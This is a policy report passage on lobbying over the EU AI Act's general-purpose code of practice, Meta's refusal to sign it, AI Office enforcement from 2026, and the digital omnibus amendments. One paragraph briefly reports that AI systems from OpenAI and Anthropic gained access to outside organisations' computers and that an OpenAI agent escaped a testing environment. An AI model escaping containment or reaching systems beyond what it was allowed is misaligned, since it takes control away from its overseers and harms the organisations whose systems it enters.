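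In March 2025, some of the European lawmakers who had shaped the AI Act warned Virkkunen against diluting the law through the code under American pressure. The third draft's changes to the list of mandatory risks gave them reason to worry. The Mission's letter probably came too late to explain those changes, since the drafters published the third draft on 11 March and Volpicelli and colleagues, writing in late April, dated the letter to "the last few weeks". Earlier American pressure might have contributed, since Vance had publicly attacked European AI regulation in February.

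Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, describes an April 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence. Drawing on interviews and lobbying papers, the groups found that model developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. Fifteen US companies took part, including Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. Civil society organisations, publishers and smaller firms were mostly limited to using emojis to vote questions and comments up or down in an online tool. Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunities through the same channels.

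Regnier's answer does not really address the workshops. If the groups described them correctly, developers had access to the chairs that others lacked. There is an innocent reason for this, since the people who build these models know best which tests are practical, but the access still gave them a better chance to shape the text. That advantage did not depend on Trump, because the drafting began while Joe Biden was president. Bram Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, blamed the Commission's own "obsession" with simplification and competitiveness for letting the lobbyists in.

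European businesses also pushed for a lighter code, while publishers and other rightsholders complained that the drafts were already too weak and conflicted with EU copyright law. The drafters sided mainly with developers on outside datasets. They made that change after the American letter, but Google had publicly objected to the copyright measures two months earlier, and nobody has reported that the letter mentioned them. Direct lobbying therefore seems a likelier explanation for the change than the letter.

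Soon after the letter arrived, the Commission also missed its 2 May deadline for the final text. The AI Office official attributed the delay to requests for a longer consultation, and there is no good evidence for a more political explanation. If the Mission wanted to stop the code, it failed, because the Commission and the member states endorsed it in the summer. At most, the letter may have helped to soften a text that companies were already softening on their own.

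### Meta and the AI Office since August 2026

Meta had still not signed by September 2026, when the Commission listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list either. Meta did sign a different AI Act code, on labelling AI-generated content, in July 2026. It warned then that too many labels could overwhelm people, according to PPC Land (2026). A company that stays out of the labelling code has to justify its methods to authorities in each member state, whereas the AI Office alone supervises the models. This may partly explain why Meta signed only the labelling code.

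Although Meta refused the code, it still had to publish a summary of the material it uses to train each model. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Muse Spark, a model it released in April 2026, and another summary covers its image generator, Muse Image. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, assesses the first summary. On the lab's criteria for the document itself, rather than its individual sections, the summary scored about 72 out of 100 for transparency and 48 for usefulness. Many developers had done less. In early August the lab counted 39 summaries across the industry and thought that 20 were missing (AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). The summaries cover only training data, so they don't show how Meta meets its safety duties.

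Muse Spark also complicates Meta's old argument about open source, because Meta released it without publishing its weights, the numbers outside developers would need to run the model themselves. In September 2026, Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of the newer Muse Spark 1.3.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for new models. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line (SCL, 2025, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% ceiling on fines would be almost $5 billion based on Meta's 2024 revenue. The unit that evaluates the models has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts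 Sunday with a 36-person team*).

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the office had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented theft, worked with outside evaluators and monitored use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Meta did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether it was one of them.

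The requests give some support to Kaplan's suspicion that a voluntary code would become hard to avoid. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects developers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If that is correct, Meta can decline to sign but is still expected to meet the code's standard, and it may have to explain why its own safeguards are as good as measures that it says go beyond the law.

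Signing the code has not spared other companies from scrutiny. In October, Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, had received requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the requests followed incidents in which the companies' AI systems gained access to outside organisations' computers. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily provided documents insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly regulates models already on the market, whereas OpenAI's agent escaped from a testing environment.

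The Commission has apparently not yet fined any developer under these rules, but it is preparing for long cases. Draft procedures from October 2026 would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

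## The rewriting of EU digital law in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, the EU postponed part of the AI Act, but not the rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission gained the power to enforce days later. The delay came from the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. Meta had lobbied for changes to these laws, and critics called the package a gift to Trump and American technology companies.

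### What the package covers

The package has two main parts. The AI part amends the AI Act and is now law. The data part mainly amends the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, the law behind Europe's cookie banners, and is still under negotiation. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission promised businesses savings of €5 billion by 2029.

Neither part amends the DMA. Salla (2026), in *Declaration on awareness of conflicts of interest*, reproduces the full title of the data proposal, which lists eleven laws to amend or repeal, and neither the DMA nor the DSA is among them. The Commission's case over Meta's ads therefore continues under an unchanged law. The proposal is still indirectly connected to the DMA, which uses the GDPR's definition of consent. The Commission also plans a later "fitness check" of the wider digital rulebook, according to IAPP's *European Commission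 outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting*, and this could include the DMA.

### The delay for high-risk AI systems

Apart from its bans, the AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep detailed records and make human oversight possible. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices.

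The Commission proposed moving the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, with an earlier start if the technical standards were ready, but the final law fixes both dates. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal in early May 2026, and the governments' ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May (Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*). Parliament approved the text on 16 June, and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, approved it on 29 June. According to the National Law Review, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have begun.

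Lawmakers also shortened the proposed delay for watermarking AI-generated content, which now ends on 2 December 2026 instead of 2 February 2027, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. They added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the law also lets more developers use sensitive personal data to detect bias and gives the AI Office a larger enforcement role.

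The delay probably matters less to Meta than to banks, employers and medical device makers, because social networks and general chatbots mostly fall outside the high-risk categories.

### Personal data for training AI

The data part could be worth more to Meta. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for using personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interest". A company that relies on legitimate interest doesn't have to ask permission, but it must need the data for a lawful purpose, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that purpose. People can object afterwards. The difference is large for a company that trains AI on billions of posts, because most users will probably neither opt in nor opt out.

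Meta already relies on legitimate interest to train AI on the public posts and comments of adult users in the EU. It began this training on 27 May 2025, after a court in Cologne had refused to stop it. Other developers often rely on legitimate interest too, but the practice is legally contested, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The Commission proposed to settle the question with a new Article 88c of the GDPR, under which developing and running AI can count as a legitimate interest. The clause made an exception where another EU law explicitly requires consent, so Meta would probably still need users' consent to combine their data from different services, because the DMA requires it.

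Member states explicitly opposed the clause in April 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported, and it was still missing from the Council's draft in June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July, and noyb's *KI* (2026) describes a leaked Irish text that again favoured AI companies' use of personal data. On 21 October the governments agreed a negotiating position that includes the clause, now numbered 88bis.

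The privacy group noyb points out that most American and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, as Meta does. That gives Ireland a motive for the reversal, but the presidency still needed the votes of many other governments. No public evidence links the reversal to a request from Washington.

In noyb's *AI* (2026), the group's founder, Max Schrems, calls the clause "a digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb reads the clause to mean that a company's interest in AI would automatically outweigh people's rights, including those of people who have never been its customers. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes a milder clause, under which the GDPR's existing article on legal grounds still applies and people keep a right to object. Under both readings, companies would not need consent. Courts would probably have to decide how far a company must still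 weigh its interests against those of the people whose data it uses.

The Commission wanted to exempt pseudonymised data from the GDPR whenever the company holding it could not identify the person. The member governments, in the Council, instead kept the current definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

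None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. MEPs have proposed more than 1,000 amendments (GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*), and their political groups still disagreed widely in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026).

### What Meta asked for

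In its response to the Commission's consultation on the package, submitted on 14 October 2025, Meta (2025) asked the Commission to pause the entire AI Act and delete its chapter on general-purpose models. It argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It also criticized the computing threshold for systemic risk, saying that a huge translation model may pose little danger while a small model built for influence operations could do real harm. This criticism is fair, but it is at least as good a reason to improve the threshold as to have no rules.

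When Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July, Kaplan complained that the code went beyond the AI Act. Three months later, Meta also wanted to remove the chapter of the Act on which the code was based. Meta might have signed a code that kept strictly to the Act, but it would still have objected to that chapter.

| Meta's request | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
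|---|---|---|
| Pause the whole AI Act | Delay the high-risk duties by up to 16 months | Law, with fixed dates |
| Delete the chapter on general-purpose models | Keep it | In force; the Commission can now impose fines |
| Cut the number of national AI authorities and create one main contact | Give the AI Office a larger role | Law; national authorities remain |
| Add innovation and economic interests to the GDPR's objectives | No such change | Data part still under negotiation |
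| Treat legitimate interest as equal to consent | Name AI development as a possible legitimate interest | Council agrees; Parliament undecided |
| Allow cookies on any GDPR legal ground, or at least exempt low-risk uses from consent | Move the rules for personal data into the GDPR, with some exemptions | Council would keep the existing rules and add exemptions; Parliament undecided |
| Report only serious data breaches, through one EU portal | Create the portal and raise the threshold for reporting | Still under negotiation |
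| Exempt AI glasses and other wearables from the rule on replaceable batteries | Outside the package | Outside the package |

Meta did best where many other companies wanted the same thing. It got nothing on general-purpose models, where the AI Act affects it most directly. Trade associations specifically requested the clause on AI training, but Meta did not do so in its submission. It argued more generally that companies rely too much on consent and that legitimate interest can protect people better.

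The submission also differs in tone from Kaplan's appeals to Trump. It cites European chief executives and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, and barely makes the discrimination argument, apart from a complaint about "protectionist implementation" of the AI Act.

In July 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported that industry found the changes too slow and digital rights groups thought they went too far.

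### The January 2026 lobbying analysis

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which had criticised the drafting of the Code of Practice, argued that technology companies had largely got what they wanted from the omnibus too. Their *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares eight of the proposed changes with passages from lobbying papers. For seven, it quotes technology companies or their associations asking for something similar. It attributes the eighth, looser limits on fully automated decisions, mainly to insurers. The groups also report that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million.

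Some industry requests closely match the Commission's proposals. DigitalEurope, a trade association, asked the EU to delay the high-risk duties until a year after the technical standards appeared. Other matches are looser. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take disproportionate effort, whereas the Commission proposed to let companies refuse people who abuse this right for purposes other than data protection.

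Even a close match does not show that the lobbying caused the change, since the Commission may have had its own reasons or heard the same request from others. Matches are also easy to find with this method, because the groups started from changes the Commission proposed and looked for companies that wanted them, and in a large consultation someone usually does. A stronger test would also count the demands the Commission rejected, including several in Meta's submission.

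The analysis contains little about Meta. Among the matching positions, it quotes the company only once, on pausing the AI Act. Most of the other quotations come from Google, Microsoft and trade associations. Meta may well have worked through the associations, because DigitalEurope's members include all the largest technology companies. But the rise in spending covers the whole industry, and it measures companies' effort rather than their success.

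The groups did find that Meta had met far-right members of the European Parliament 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with once in the previous term. Far-right parties gained seats in 2024, but not nearly enough to explain the increase.

### The Commission's reasons and American pressure

The Commission said the package would achieve the same regulatory objectives "at a lower administrative cost" (Pinsent Masons' *EU to address ‘consent fatigue’ and AI Act ‘challenges’*). Its official reason for the high-risk delay was that companies needed the technical standards and guidelines before the duties began (Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). Meta made the same point, which is a good one because a developer cannot easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard.

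Calls to simplify EU digital law predate Trump's second term. In a report on European competitiveness for the Commission, published in September 2024, two months before Trump won the election, Draghi blamed heavy regulation for holding back technology companies. On the report's first anniversary, he called for a pause on the AI Act's high-risk rules and a "radical simplification" of the GDPR. The Commission opened its consultation on the simplification package the same day, 16 September 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *Commission collects feedback to simplify rules on data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence*.

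The Commission had also dropped a proposed AI law before Kaplan spoke in Munich. On 11 February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the AI liability directive, a 2022 proposal to help people harmed by AI win compensation in court. It said it saw no prospect of agreement among lawmakers. Virkkunen denied that month that the EU was easing its AI rules because of American pressure, and said the EU wanted to be more competitive. Kaplan's remark came too late to have influenced the decision, but American pressure in general could have. Zuckerberg had made his complaints in January, and Vance attacked European AI regulation in Paris on the day of the announcement.

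In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also asked the Commission in an open letter to pause the AI Act for two years. The Commission said there would be no pause. Four months later it proposed one for high-risk systems, but not for general-purpose models, which the letter had also mentioned.

By then, the standards were further behind, Draghi had asked for a pause, and Meta's submission listed five governments, including Germany's, that wanted simpler AI rules. Trump's tariff threat in August had added to American pressure. In early November, the Financial Times reported, citing a senior EU official, that the Commission had been discussing adjustments to the AI Act with the Trump administration. That report does not fit easily with the Commission's denials. Still, the European reasons seem enough to explain a delay for high-risk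 systems, and American pressure may have made it easier to propose one then.

The package did not satisfy the US government. On 24 November, five days after the proposal, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, met EU trade ministers in Brussels. He said afterwards that the United States could resolve the dispute over its 50% tariffs on European steel and aluminium if the EU found a more "balanced" approach to its digital rules.

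Ribera called the demand "blackmail", and Šefčovič said the EU's rules did not discriminate against American companies. Less than two weeks later, the Commission fined X under the DSA. The omnibus was unlikely to settle the dispute with Washington, because it left out the two laws that the administration complained about most.

### The dispute over Aura Salla

In February 2026, Parliament's industry committee appointed Aura Salla its rapporteur for the data part. A rapporteur drafts Parliament's position and leads its side in negotiations with the Council. Salla, a Finnish member of the European People's Party, was Meta's head of EU affairs from May 2020 to April 2023.

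Seven watchdog organisations, including Transparency International EU and the two groups behind the lobbying analysis, asked the committee to withdraw the appointment. Their letter, *Call to withdraw Aura Salla’s appointment as rapporteur of the Digital Omnibus*, says that Salla had lobbied on EU privacy rules for Meta and had met the company at least twice since entering Parliament. Many of her former colleagues still lobbied MEPs. The organisations also complained that she had not listed her Meta job as a potential conflict of interest in her declaration for the role. Meta has a large stake in the file because, by the organisations' count, regulators had fined it €2.6 billion under the GDPR in five years.

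The letter also quotes Meta calling the EU's digital rules a "hostile regulatory regime". The phrase apparently comes from the company's 2025 submission to the White House on AI policy. If so, Meta complained about European rules in a formal document to the US government as well as in speeches and private meetings.

Salla denied bias and said that she had filed her transparency declarations correctly, according to Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2026). She told The Brussels Times (*Ex-Meta lobbyist put in charge of EU's digital rules*) that she wanted clear, workable rules that support competitiveness and continue to protect people's rights. Sara Matthieu, a Belgian Green on the committee, called the appointment "unacceptable". Yvan Verougstraete, a Belgian centrist and one of the committee's vice-chairs, said that it raised legitimate questions but that poachers sometimes make the best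 gamekeepers. He added that other members would debate and amend the text.

No replacement was reported, so Salla apparently kept the role of rapporteur. Her job at Meta had ended almost three years before the appointment, and she cannot pass anything alone. But a rapporteur writes the draft that everyone else must amend, which is an advantage on a file with more than 1,000 amendments.
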